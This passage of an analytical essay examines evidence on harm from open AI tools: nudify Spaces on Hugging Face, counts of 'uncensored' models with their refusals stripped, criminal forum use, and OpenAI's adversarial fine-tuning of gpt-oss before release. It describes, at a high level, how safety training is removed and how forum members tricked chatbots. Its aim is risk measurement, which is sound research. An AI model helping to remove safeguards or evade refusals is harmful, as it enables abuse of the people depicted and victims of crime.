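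Some may have opened Grok's own app. It rose from 44th place in Apple's app store on 26 December to fourth by around the time of the first restriction. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reports that Grok's share of the American chatbot market grew from 14 per cent in December to 17.8 per cent in January. Publicity could explain both rises, and most people presumably use the app for other things.

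Publicity would also complicate a proper test, because news coverage of one undressing tool sends people looking for others. Open tools could therefore have gained users in January even if nobody had moved over from Grok. Timing would help separate the two effects, because the publicity began in the first days of the month, while substitution should have started after the 8th. Researchers could also check whether requests on deepfake forums dipped during the Grok surge and recovered afterwards, as they should have if Grok was replacing open tools.

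The national blocks allow a cleaner comparison. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok on 12 January, so researchers could compare visits to nudify sites and downloads of open image models from those countries with those from neighbours that did not block it. They would have to allow for people who used VPNs to get round the blocks. X also promised to block sexualised images wherever they are illegal, but AFP reported that it was unclear which places this covered.

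Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's synthetic control would suit the forums, with a new start date and weekly counts from November 2025 to March 2026. They took the posts for their earlier study from a public archive, so the data for a new one may well still exist.

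## Hugging Face's hosted image editors

A visitor to Hugging Face can use an open image model almost as easily as people on X could use Grok. Besides storing models, the site hosts about 1.5 million "Spaces", web pages where visitors can run a model without installing anything. In an image-editing Space, the visitor uploads a picture and types an instruction, and a remote machine returns an altered version.

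Spaces make it harder to distinguish publishing weights from offering a service. TechRepublic's *Hugging Face Deepfake Tests Raise New Risks for AI Procurement* (2026) points out that the platform, the model's publisher, the app's developer and the company that runs the model may all be different parties. Hugging Face can fill more than one of these roles, since it also rents out graphics processors for Spaces from $0.60 an hour.

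A visitor can't switch off a filter in someone else's Space, as someone who has downloaded the weights can, so the filter works much as it would in a closed service. Hugging Face can also take the Space down, though another user could build a new one on the same weights. Hugging Face could close every image-editing Space and still distribute the models, so the abuse that Spaces add is a separate quantity from the abuse that the weights add.

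### Testing the tools

In *Unmoderated by Design*, written for AI Forensics, the non-profit that had earlier sampled Grok's images, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) studied Spaces. On 25 June 2026, they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each. They used a language model, GLM-5.2, to read the source code of those that produce images or video. There were nearly 500 of these, according to a senator's letter published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026).

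Only about 15 of the Spaces, or 3 per cent, had code to check the output before showing it to the visitor. None screened the visitor's instruction or uploaded picture. Most of those that checked the output used a detector supplied with Stable Diffusion, which returns an error when it finds a sexually explicit image.

A review of a Space's code can miss safeguards elsewhere. The model may be bad at generating nudity because its developer filtered the training data, or an outside company that runs the model may block some requests. So the other 97 per cent may not all produce sexual images.

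Bouchaud and Semenzin tested this on a much smaller group. They gave the models behind nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and a single plain instruction to make her topless. Seven did so. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, called the nine the most used on the site, but they were ranked by Hugging Face's default order of "relevance", which may not match use. If the nine were a random sample of editors, seven out of nine would be consistent with a true share of about 40 to 97 per cent of all editors. Visitors would see these nine first, however, so they may account for a good deal of use.

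### A week of requests

To find out what visitors want, the researchers set up image-editing Spaces and logged what people submitted over one week. They didn't promote these Spaces or brand them as sexual. Every visitor received an error message instead of an image. Removing duplicates left 1,081 requests in 33 languages. The researchers classified these with Google's open model Gemma 4 and checked a subset by hand.

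The study gives its results as percentages of different totals. The approximate counts below are calculated from them.

| Requests | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| The same, where that person was a woman | 95% of the row above | 622 |
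| Sexual and targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable individual | 3.6% of all | 39 |

The researchers recorded no internet addresses, accounts or device details, and visitors to the Spaces were told not to submit personal information or pictures they had no rights to. AI Forensics informed Hugging Face before publishing. Visitors didn't know that researchers would read their requests, and the people in the photographs had no say. Asking visitors for consent would probably have deterred the people the study was about.

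Monitored requests can show whether someone used a general image editor to restore an old family picture or to undress someone in it. The same file can do both, and either use adds the same amount to the download total. Hawkins and colleagues could go by a model's name and tags, but those reveal little about a general editor. Requests also pick up people with no public profile.

Civitai counted the prompts it flagged but did not give the total number of prompts. AI Forensics knew how many requests its Spaces had received, so it could calculate a share as well as a count.

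### From requests to people

Nobody knows how many visitors sent the 1,081 requests. Someone who gets an error may well reword the instruction and try again, and removing exact duplicates wouldn't catch that. Suppose visitors who wanted sexual pictures tried five times each on average, while the others tried once. The 789 sexual requests would then come from about 158 people and the 292 other requests from 292 people, so only 35 per cent of visitors would have wanted sexual pictures. Recording no accounts protected visitors but made this impossible to check. A random code for each browser session, deleted at the end of the week, would have given a rough count of repeat attempts with little loss of privacy.

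Bouchaud and Semenzin call 73 per cent a lower bound because their Spaces had no sexual branding. That is probably right for Spaces that advertise nudity, but the share could be lower for ordinary image editors. Someone who wants to remove a background can choose a well-known editor with thousands of likes, while someone whose request other tools have blocked has more reason to try an unknown one. The study doesn't record whether visitors came from the site's own search, a list of new Spaces or a link on a forum. There were so few requests that one link on a deepfake forum could have brought in much of the week's traffic.

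The researchers received about 154 requests a day in total, but the study also doesn't give the number of Spaces they ran, so we can't calculate an average per Space and multiply it by the number of editors on the site. Even if we could, the average for a new editor might be a poor guide to a popular one.

Some of the 655 requests to sexualise a person may not have been abusive. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it is unclear how many of the pictures showed real people, and a few visitors may have uploaded pictures of themselves. The count of 53 cases involving minors depends on how well Gemma judged age. The study gives no error rate, but if Gemma mistook 2 per cent of the adults for minors, about 15 of the 53 cases would be errors. A few persistent visitors could also account for many of the 53.

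Seven-ninths of the 655 requests, or about 509, is not a reliable estimate of how many images working Spaces would have returned, because the seven models had complied with one fairly mild instruction and many of the real requests were far more explicit. The study can't show whether visitors later got their picture from another tool or shared it.

OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026), an entry in an incident database, classes the study as an incident of actual harm. Its AI-generated explanation describes the tools as having produced sexualised content without consent, "including images of minors". In the study, though, the woman in the test picture didn't exist and the monitored Spaces produced no images. Visitors to working Spaces have very probably made such images, but the entry documents no case of it. The study gets one entry however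 many abusive images visitors made that week, so a count of entries doesn't measure the number of images.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content that lacks the explicit consent of the people shown, so the dispute is over enforcement. In July 2025, after reporters found models on Hugging Face that had been banned from Civitai, the company's head of communications told Transformer that staff were "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines". She asked people to report such content, but didn't answer a question about whether the company was acting without waiting for reports.

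A year later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who hosted more than a dozen LoRAs for making sexual deepfakes of people in and around politics. Most of the uploaders Transformer had identified in 2025 still appeared to have accounts, though some or all of their models were gone. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the company or the uploader deleted a file, or how many people had used it before then.

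Hugging Face responded to the Spaces study in WIRED, and the senator's letter summarises the response. The company acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers of image-editing tools had adopted and said it was working on the problem. It also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was not technically possible. A single filter would indeed be hard to impose, because different people have written Spaces in different ways and some Spaces may send the work to outside companies.

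But a hub can test a tool without reading anyone's prompts. On 5 August, AI Forensics announced on its project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a prototype that automatically checks whether an app can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. AI Forensics ran it on Spaces and found some that could. Such a test would presumably flag many general editors with legitimate uses, as the manual test did. Hugging Face would then have to choose between deleting them and requiring their operators to add a filter.

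In her letter of 30 July, US Senator Margaret Hassan asked what review a Space undergoes before the public can use it and how Hugging Face detects prompts that break its rules. She also asked how many tools it had identified as able to make such images, how many it had removed, and how a person shown in an image could notify the company. She requested answers by 20 August. Her questions suggest that this information was not publicly available.

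Even full answers to her questions would not give a rate of abuse, because she didn't ask how often people had used the tools, how long the tools had stayed online before removal, or how many of them had come back.

Loupia reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the French police's online reporting service and the media regulator. Euronews' *UE : l'interdiction des IA de deepfakes sexuels entre en vigueur* (2026) reports that an EU ban on AI tools for sexual deepfakes took effect on 2 December. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that the ban also covers systems that lack reasonable safeguards, though Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, relays the worry that a ban aimed at apps will miss tools hosted on Hugging Face. Researchers could compare the use of Spaces before and after the ban took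 effect if someone kept usage records from before December.

### The records a hub would need to publish

A hub could make a rate calculable by publishing seven monthly records, with models and Spaces listed separately.

| Record | What to count | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | New tools that can sexualise a photograph, estimated by testing a random sample | A larger search for bad tools would not inflate the figure |
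| Reports | Total reports, distinct tools and distinct people depicted | One tool may attract hundreds of reports |
| Removals | Tools removed, by rule broken and by who removed them | Uploaders also delete their own files |
| Time to removal | Days from upload, and from first report, to removal | A tool can do more harm the longer it stays up |
| Prior use | Downloads and runs before removal | Downloaded copies survive a removal |
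| Re-uploads | Removed tools that return, including altered copies | The same tool may be removed many times |
| Total use | All runs of image editors, with a random sample classified by purpose | A rate needs a total to divide by |

The number of editors a hub removes is of little use without records of how long each was online and how often people ran it. Suppose a hub removes 100 editors in a month, and each had been run 50 times a day. Visitors would have run them 5,000 times in total if the hub removed each one after a day, but 300,000 times if it took 60 days.

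A hub can use its record of total use to estimate how often its image editors produce sexualised images of people. Suppose visitors run the editors 3 million times in a month. The hub draws 10,000 of these runs at random and finds 800 in which someone asked for a sexualised image of a person in a photograph and received it. That is 80 per 1,000 runs, or about 240,000 images a month. The hub has to sample runs rather than Spaces, because sampling Spaces would give an editor with ten visitors the same weight as one with a million.

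Collecting this sample would mean examining pictures that people uploaded for innocent reasons. Software could classify each run and keep only the totals, while people check a small number of runs for errors. The hub would also need access to the requests, some of which may pass only through the Space's operator or an outside company.

The result would still be a rate of abuse on one hub. To estimate how much of that abuse wouldn't have happened without hosting, researchers need a change in access, which Hugging Face could create by adding mandatory filters to its image editors in random order. As with Civitai's ban, they would have to subtract any abuse that moved to unfiltered Spaces from the drop on filtered ones. Hugging Face's records wouldn't show how much had moved to nudify apps.

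## Counting uncensored language models

Hugging Face could measure what visitors do in its Spaces, but it can't see what people do with a language model after downloading it. Researchers studying uncensored models have therefore mostly counted model files. Makers remove a model's trained refusals through further training or by editing the weights directly, and many advertise this in the model's name, so the files are easy to search for.

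Three teams have counted uncensored models on Hugging Face. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 in data running to July 2025. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found 8,608 two months later. 10a Labs, whose data run to March 2026, found 3,471 original models and 8,164 compressed copies. The number of uncensored models almost certainly didn't fall by a quarter in the summer of 2025, so the teams must have counted different things.

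### Three searches

| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models published | March 2022 to July 2025 | Up to September 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| Search | 15 terms such as "uncensored", 41 mainstream model names, two smaller lists | 18 terms, including "roleplay" | 55 terms, some Chinese or Japanese, plus everything from 15 prolific accounts |
| How models qualified | Software judged each model by its description and its relatives | A matching term, after filtering by type of model | GPT-5 judged each model once |
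| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,182, including 547 merged models |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | About 4,090 | 8,164 |

Much of the confusion comes from compressed copies, which store each of a model's numbers less precisely. A model with 8 billion numbers takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, small enough for an ordinary laptop. Lin and colleagues count each compressed copy as another uncensored model. Without the copies, their total falls to 2,951, fewer than the 4,018 originals and merged models that 10a Labs found.

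Even the 3,471 originals are not all distinct models, because 10a Labs counts repositories, the pages on which people publish model files. If ten people each uncensor the same version of Qwen and publish the result, they add ten originals to the count, although the ten models may behave similarly. Comparing hashes, as 404 Media did with the models Civitai deleted, would identify exact duplicates but not models that are only similar.

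The two totals are close partly by coincidence, because they also cover different periods. 10a Labs leaves out everything published before January 2024, including the first wave of uncensored models in 2023, but covers eight months that Lin and colleagues could not.

Sokhansanj's search terms are broader in some ways. Many makers use "roleplay" for models that write interactive fiction, and such a model may still refuse to help with a crime. "Jailbreak" could match a model trained to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. Sokhansanj kept ambiguous cases and did not check each model's safety training. 10a Labs used GPT-5 to screen every candidate and excluded 30 per cent of them. Excluding the same share from Sokhansanj's count of 8,608 would leave about 6,000. The true figure could be higher or lower, since the searches differed and nobody compared GPT-5's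 decisions with a person's.

Sokhansanj also tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe requests. They complied with 80 per cent of the requests on average, compared with 19 per cent for five unmodified models. But he chose the 20 from models that appeared to have had their safeguards altered. The test is good evidence that models without safeguards comply far more often, but it doesn't measure how many of the 8,608 models have had their safeguards removed.

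A model's label is an imperfect guide to its behaviour. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, gave 2,400 prompts to popular variants of open models and measured how often the output was abusive. One variant advertised as uncensored produced abusive text 10 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent for the model it came from. Another produced abusive text 0.8 per cent of the time, barely more than the 0.6 per cent for its original model. The second variant may still have been uncensored in the usual sense, because a model can stop refusing requests without becoming abusive.

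The same three researchers fine-tuned one of Google's small Gemma models on 15,000 ordinary examples, and its rate of abusive output rose from 1.1 to 8.8 per cent. Someone who accidentally weakened a model's safeguards this way would have no reason to call it uncensored, so a search by name would probably miss the model.

### A base model with 20 million downloads

Lin and colleagues define an uncensored model as one without proper filtering and safeguards, whether or not anybody removed them. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B, an ordinary base model from the French company Mistral AI. It had been trained to continue text but not yet to act as an assistant and refuse some requests, so it had no safety training to remove.

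This choice hardly affects the number of models, but it greatly changes the number of downloads. The study's average of 15,461 downloads per model implies a total of about 179 million. Seven of the ten most downloaded models are ordinary releases from Mistral AI and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, which together account for about 73 million downloads. Leaving them out would reduce the list from 11,598 models to 11,591 and cut downloads by about two-fifths. The three Mistral releases among them have 42.5 million downloads, almost as many as the 43.1 million that Sokhansanj recorded for all 8,608 repositories.

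The broad definition suits some questions, because a criminal who wants a model that answers everything doesn't care whether it used to refuse. The sellers of one criminal chatbot, for example, said it ran on an early EleutherAI model. But Mistral-7B belongs in the baseline for measuring what the fine-tuning community adds, because people could have used it even if nobody had ever published an uncensored variant.

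### The removal tool of late 2025

Late in 2025 a programmer released a tool that automates the removal of safety training, which had taken some expertise. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October and 132 in November. Makers published about 89 new originals a month over the 22 months before the tool appeared, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months.

These figures allow an event study, which compares a series before and after a dated event. The simplest estimate is that the tool added 338 − 89 = 249 originals a month. This assumes that output would otherwise have stayed at its earlier average of 89, but the November figures cast doubt on that. The 132 models made with the tool were 55.5 per cent of that month's output, so the total was about 238. The other 106 or so, made without the tool, already exceeded the earlier average.

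Suppose monthly output had risen steadily from 47 in January 2024 to 131 in October 2025. The average would still be 89, but extending the trend would give about 142 a month after the tool appeared. The estimated effect would then be 196 a month instead of 249. 10a Labs has the publication dates needed to fit the actual trend.

There is little sign that the tool's output replaced originals that makers would have produced by other methods. The tool accounted for 54 per cent of new originals in early 2026, which leaves roughly 155 a month from other or unknown methods, well above the old average. Some of the 155 may also have come from the tool, because a fifth of all originals carry no information about how they were made.

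Other causes could have contributed to the increase. Sokhansanj noticed that earlier jumps in the number of uncensored models tended to follow the release of major base models, so a popular release that winter would have raised output anyway. Older models may also have disappeared before 10a Labs collected its data, which would make the counts for earlier months too low. Still, output nearly quadrupled just as the tool appeared, and over half of the new models were made with it, so the tool very probably caused most of the increase.

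A larger number of originals doesn't mean an equally large increase in what people can do. People using the tool published 4.6 models each on average, and one account worked through 72 families of base models in 79 days. Many of the new models therefore came from people processing one base model after another.

Later counts can mix originals with copies. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (May 2026) reports more than 6,000 models made with one removal method, up from about 600 in 2024. Two months earlier, 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals across all methods, so the 6,000 very likely include many compressed copies.

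### Why applications grew first

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. Programmers published about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, several months before the removal tool existed, so the tool can't have started the acceleration.

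10a Labs attributes the rise to easier distribution. By then a popular registry let people install a compressed model with a single command. The descriptions of 43 per cent of the applications mention this registry, while 14 per cent mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of uncensored models, which the registry offers by default, powers 30 per cent of the applications.

This explanation is plausible, but the percentages show where developers got their models, not why more developers started building applications. AI coding assistants were also making all kinds of software easier to write in 2025. Researchers could test the explanation by counting applications that use ordinary models from the same registry. If their number grew just as fast, the growth may have had nothing to do with uncensored models in particular.

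The order of events weakens the idea that each additional model leads to additional use. An application needs only one working model, so once developers can install one easily, another 250 originals a month may change very little. A stripped version of a much better base model could matter more, because it would offer abilities that existing models lack. The application figures also stop in late 2025, too early to show a delayed effect of the tool.

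### Removing a model that others have copied

On average, other people have made 2.4 compressed copies of each original. One maker's 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's average about two. An obscure model may have no copies, in which case deleting it could remove it from public view.

Deleting the original upload of a popular model may do little to reduce downloads if copies remain available. Suppose people download a model 1,000 times a month, 200 times from the original page and 800 times from copies. If the hub deletes the original and 150 of those 200 downloads move to a copy, the deletion prevents 50 downloads a month, or 5 per cent, even though the hub can accurately report that it removed the original.

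Lin and colleagues also found copies of 3,826 of the models they studied, a third of the total, on at least one of five platforms other than Hugging Face. Many smaller platforms automatically import models from Hugging Face, so models can spread without anyone trying to evade a ban.

Three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, so acting against a few accounts would remove more files than acting against the thousand or so makers. Hugging Face no longer hosts one of the three, which had published 936 copies. 10a Labs says copies of these models persist elsewhere, but gives no count. Removing half of the copies would not make half of the models unavailable, because several accounts may have copied the same model, and anyone with the original can compress it again.

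The number of people who use the copies is uncertain. Sokhansanj attributes only 10.1 per cent of downloads to compressed models and concludes that users prefer full-precision versions. That figure looks too low, because a single account in the same data, which 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of compressed copies, has 21.5 per cent of all downloads. Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled models as uncompressed, which may explain the discrepancy.

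### Advertised purpose

Evidence of misuse can be about what a product's maker advertises, what people do with the product, or a crime that someone completes with it. The application counts are almost entirely evidence of the purposes that makers advertise.

10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub, and an AI classifier labelled 411 of them, or 25 per cent, explicitly malicious. The label covered applications designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that depends on the lack of safeguards. The classifier labelled all the others "ambiguous", including ordinary-sounding programs for processing documents. No person checked a sample of its decisions.

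The breakdown by function gives some reason for caution. The 1,643 include 257 cybersecurity tools, 9 malware generators and 92 applications for sexual role-play or stories, a total of 358. Even if all 358 were malicious, at least 53 of the 411 would have to be something else, such as a general chatbot.

In an earlier search, Lin and colleagues identified 229 GitHub applications that used models on their list. Two human reviewers classed 14 of them, or 6 per cent, as malicious, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The same share of 1,643 would be about 100 applications, a quarter of the 411. The two searches covered different periods and used different definitions, so some of the gap may be real.

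Lin and colleagues also found 52 commercial websites and apps running on models from their list. They could identify the models behind only 65 of 188 candidates, so the real number is probably higher. Thirty-seven of the 52 offered sexual role-play, and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. Most also gave users a choice of ordinary models, so a customer may never have used an uncensored one.

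The study classifies sexual role-play as a malicious service, though much of it is adult fiction and legal. But one role-play service, with over 14,000 active users, had hosted prompts describing child sexual abuse, and after it began removing those prompts, people kept looking for ways around its rules. The 14,000 figure covers all users of the service, so it doesn't show how many people sought that material.

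Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that referred to uncensored models among 16,106 on three underground forums. Twenty advertised applications, and the other 12 explained how to build one. The listings show that some people wanted to sell such tools to criminals or share them, but not that anyone bought one or that the tools worked. The search relied on model names, so it would have missed sellers who kept the name secret.

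Many people have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A security tester may need to write an attack to check a client's defences, and a novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that legitimate uses include catching criminals and cybersecurity research. The removal tool's developer argued in the same article that a very small group of companies otherwise decides what is acceptable. Only 413 of the 11,598 models that Lin and colleagues found advertised offensive cybersecurity, while 3,446 advertised adult role-play. Some of the 413 will have been for defenders, because testing a system and breaking into it take many of the same skills.

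### Use and completed crime

Forum discussions give some idea of what criminals do with these models. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 AI-related threads posted on cybercrime forums between November 2022 and December 2025, and analysed 3,203 of them closely. Forum members were very interested in chatbots without restrictions, and many asked for free access. But the researchers found no significant evidence of members describing success in using them to learn hacking or produce working tools.

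Discussion of these chatbots has declined since early 2024. Members mostly preferred mainstream products, which they tried to trick into answering. By late 2024 the tricks often stopped working within a week, and some members turned to open models on their own computers but found them slower and much less useful. In additional data up to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues saw members adopting Anthropic's Claude in large numbers, mainly for generic programming.

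Successful criminals have good reason to keep quiet, and the study doesn't cover organised crime groups or governments. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums would gain customers and status by demonstrating a method that worked, so more evidence should have appeared. This argument is fair for amateurs and small traders, but less convincing for professional groups that don't need customers from a forum. The complaints about quality may also soon be out of date. NPR reported in May 2026 that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

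*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a dark web fraud forum, comes closer to the crimes themselves by sorting discussions by the stage of a fraud. Members often mentioned AI when discussing tools and techniques, but only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events involved AI at the stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the proceeds. Secrecy alone can't easily explain this, because members did discuss those later stages. Fraudsters may still have used AI-written messages without thinking them worth mentioning, and the figures cover all AI, not just uncensored models.

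Researchers can get closer to actual use by looking for running models instead of published files. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, found open models running on 175,000 publicly reachable machines in 130 countries over 293 days. About 23,000 of these machines produced most of the activity. The scan identified which models the machines were running, so repeated scans could track the share of machines that offer uncensored variants. They would miss computers that don't accept outside connections, probably including most home machines.

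None of these sources counts completed crimes. To count the crimes that involved uncensored models, investigators would need to record which model, if any, they find on a suspect's computer and whether the suspect used it for the offence. Even then, these cases would count only towards the raw attribution. The forum evidence suggests that many offenders prefer mainstream chatbots or ready-made scripts, so a good number of the crimes might have happened without an uncensored model.

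## Testing gpt-oss before release

OpenAI released the weights of two language models on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it tried to estimate how much harm the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, might add, although there were no downloads, variants or crimes to count yet. Outsiders would be able to remove the model's refusals and train it for harmful purposes, so OpenAI's researchers did this themselves and tested the results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the work, which covered biology and cybersecurity.

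### The tests and the scores

The researchers assumed a skilled attacker who could spend a million dollars or more on computing but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero with little loss of ability. They then used OpenAI's best methods to train one version for biology and another for hacking. OpenAI kept both versions private.

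OpenAI compared the biology version of gpt-oss with three open models: DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. It also used an internal copy of o3, its closed model, that didn't refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which it considers a model to significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get elsewhere.

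| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 | Below their 80% |
| Errors in published procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below their 54% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Lower | Clearly above all three | Below their 36% |
| Long answers about biological threats | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three | Above their 20% |

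SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the biology version scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) mainly compares the hacking version with o3, which scored 3 percentage points higher on challenges from professional-level hacking contests. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The additional training made little difference, and most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Ordinary progress in AI agents could therefore make later models better at hacking even if nobody trained them for it.

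### From test scores to "limited" harm

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that neither version reached High. In the original abstract, the researchers wrote only that their results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the version of the paper published in 2026, they concluded that "the net new harm from releasing gpt-oss is limited".

This conclusion rests on two comparisons. The specially trained versions mostly scored below o3, which was below High, so gpt-oss should be below High too. They also scored little higher than existing open models, which people could already misuse, so the release would give few people an ability they lacked.

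The comparison with other open models is fairly strong. OpenAI tested those models without training them for misuse, so it probably underestimated what they could do and overestimated gpt-oss's lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index of general ability. On that index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, DeepSeek R1 142.2 and Qwen 3 Thinking 145.8. The margins of error overlap, and the index doesn't specifically measure biological knowledge, but there is no sign in the scores that gpt-oss was ahead.

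OpenAI's o3 is a less convincing guide to what attackers already had. The public version refuses many harmful requests, and OpenAI can ban people who keep making them. The researchers used the internal copy to approximate what someone might get from o3 by tricking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. If those methods are difficult in practice, the comparison overstates how useful the alternatives to gpt-oss were to attackers.

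The argument also depends on test scores tracking real misuse. Most of the biology tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins, and answering a question about an experiment is easier than carrying it out. The simulated networks were simpler than real companies' networks. Scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, and the smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory. A model that is no more capable than its rivals could still add harm if many more people can run it. OpenAI acknowledges this possibility but did not estimate how many people would attempt misuse, so its conclusion about capability does not give a rate of harm.

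The weakest assumption is that outsiders will not later do better than OpenAI did. The weights remain available as training methods improve, and the researchers say their training data were small and incomplete. For their main hacking score, they allowed the model 12 attempts at each challenge, but they estimated that 367 would be enough to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker working on a private machine but would probably attract attention on a live system.

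The August 2025 test of gpt-oss can't rule out gains from training methods that did not exist then. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". However, Z.ai has far more resources than most criminals, and gpt-oss may have had less room for improvement.

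The phrase "net new harm" also covers more than OpenAI tested. OpenAI looked for severe harm in biology and hacking and did not measure ordinary fraud, for example. Its evidence supports the narrower conclusion that gpt-oss added little to what people could already do in those two fields in August 2025.

OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods. SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent. But OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to the lack of external oversight and call the comparison with existing models "a moving target".

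### Ten small increases

The open models available for comparison changed during the study. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1 as its main open comparison, but Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through, the latter only 11 days before gpt-oss. OpenAI cited both as evidence that gpt-oss did not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. The same model would probably have looked like a bigger advance a month earlier.

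A moving baseline can hide the cumulative increase that Bengio and colleagues warned about. Suppose criminals use open models to carry out 1,000 successful attacks a month. Ten developers then release one model each, and each release raises the number of attacks by 5 per cent.

| Release | Attacks a month before | Attacks a month after | Increase over previous level | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
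| First | 1,000 | 1,050 | 5% | 5% |
| Fifth | 1,216 | 1,276 | 5% | 28% |
| Tenth | 1,551 | 1,629 | 5% | 63% |

If every developer had a rule against raising attacks by more than 8 per cent, all ten releases would pass.

A developer can fairly reply that it controls only its own release. If the tenth developer withholds its model, attacks stay at 1,551 a month instead of returning to 1,000, so 5 per cent is the right figure for that developer's decision.

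But each release affects what the next developer can justify releasing. If the ninth developer had withheld its model, attacks would have stayed at 1,477 a month. A tenth model that took them to 1,629 would have caused a 10 per cent increase and broken the 8 per cent rule. The ninth release therefore made the tenth look acceptable, but the ninth developer's assessment would not have included this effect.

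OpenAI's researchers recognised the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI's High threshold accounts for absolute risk to some extent, because it doesn't change when a competitor releases a model, but other developers don't have to use it.

The original marginal-risk framework left assessors to choose a baseline, and the right choice depends on what they want to know.

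| Baseline | Question it answers | Answer for the tenth release |
|---|---|---|
| Everything available the day before | How much harm would withholding this model prevent now? | 78 attacks a month, or 5% of the previous level |
| Everything available before the first release | How much have all ten releases added? | 629 attacks a month, or 63% |
| A fixed danger threshold | Is this ability too dangerous to publish, whatever others have done? | Depends on the threshold |
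| What other developers will probably release later | How much sooner does the harm arrive? | Depends on the wait for an equivalent model |

A developer deciding about one model needs the first and last of these answers, while a government considering rules for all developers needs the total, because its rules could affect all ten releases.

### How much sooner a capability arrives

If another developer would soon have published an equally capable open model, a release adds harm only until that model would have appeared. Suppose a release leads to 20 additional crimes a month, and the other model would have appeared three months later. The release then adds 60 crimes in total, or 140 if the other model would have taken seven months.

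We can't observe how long the wait would have been, but the lag between closed and open models is a clue. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by finding the first date on which a publicly available closed model matched an open model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the gap grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

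Open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the hacking lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. For general ability, Epoch AI's latest figure is an average lag of 4 months between January and May 2026, compared with about 3 months in its October 2025 estimate.

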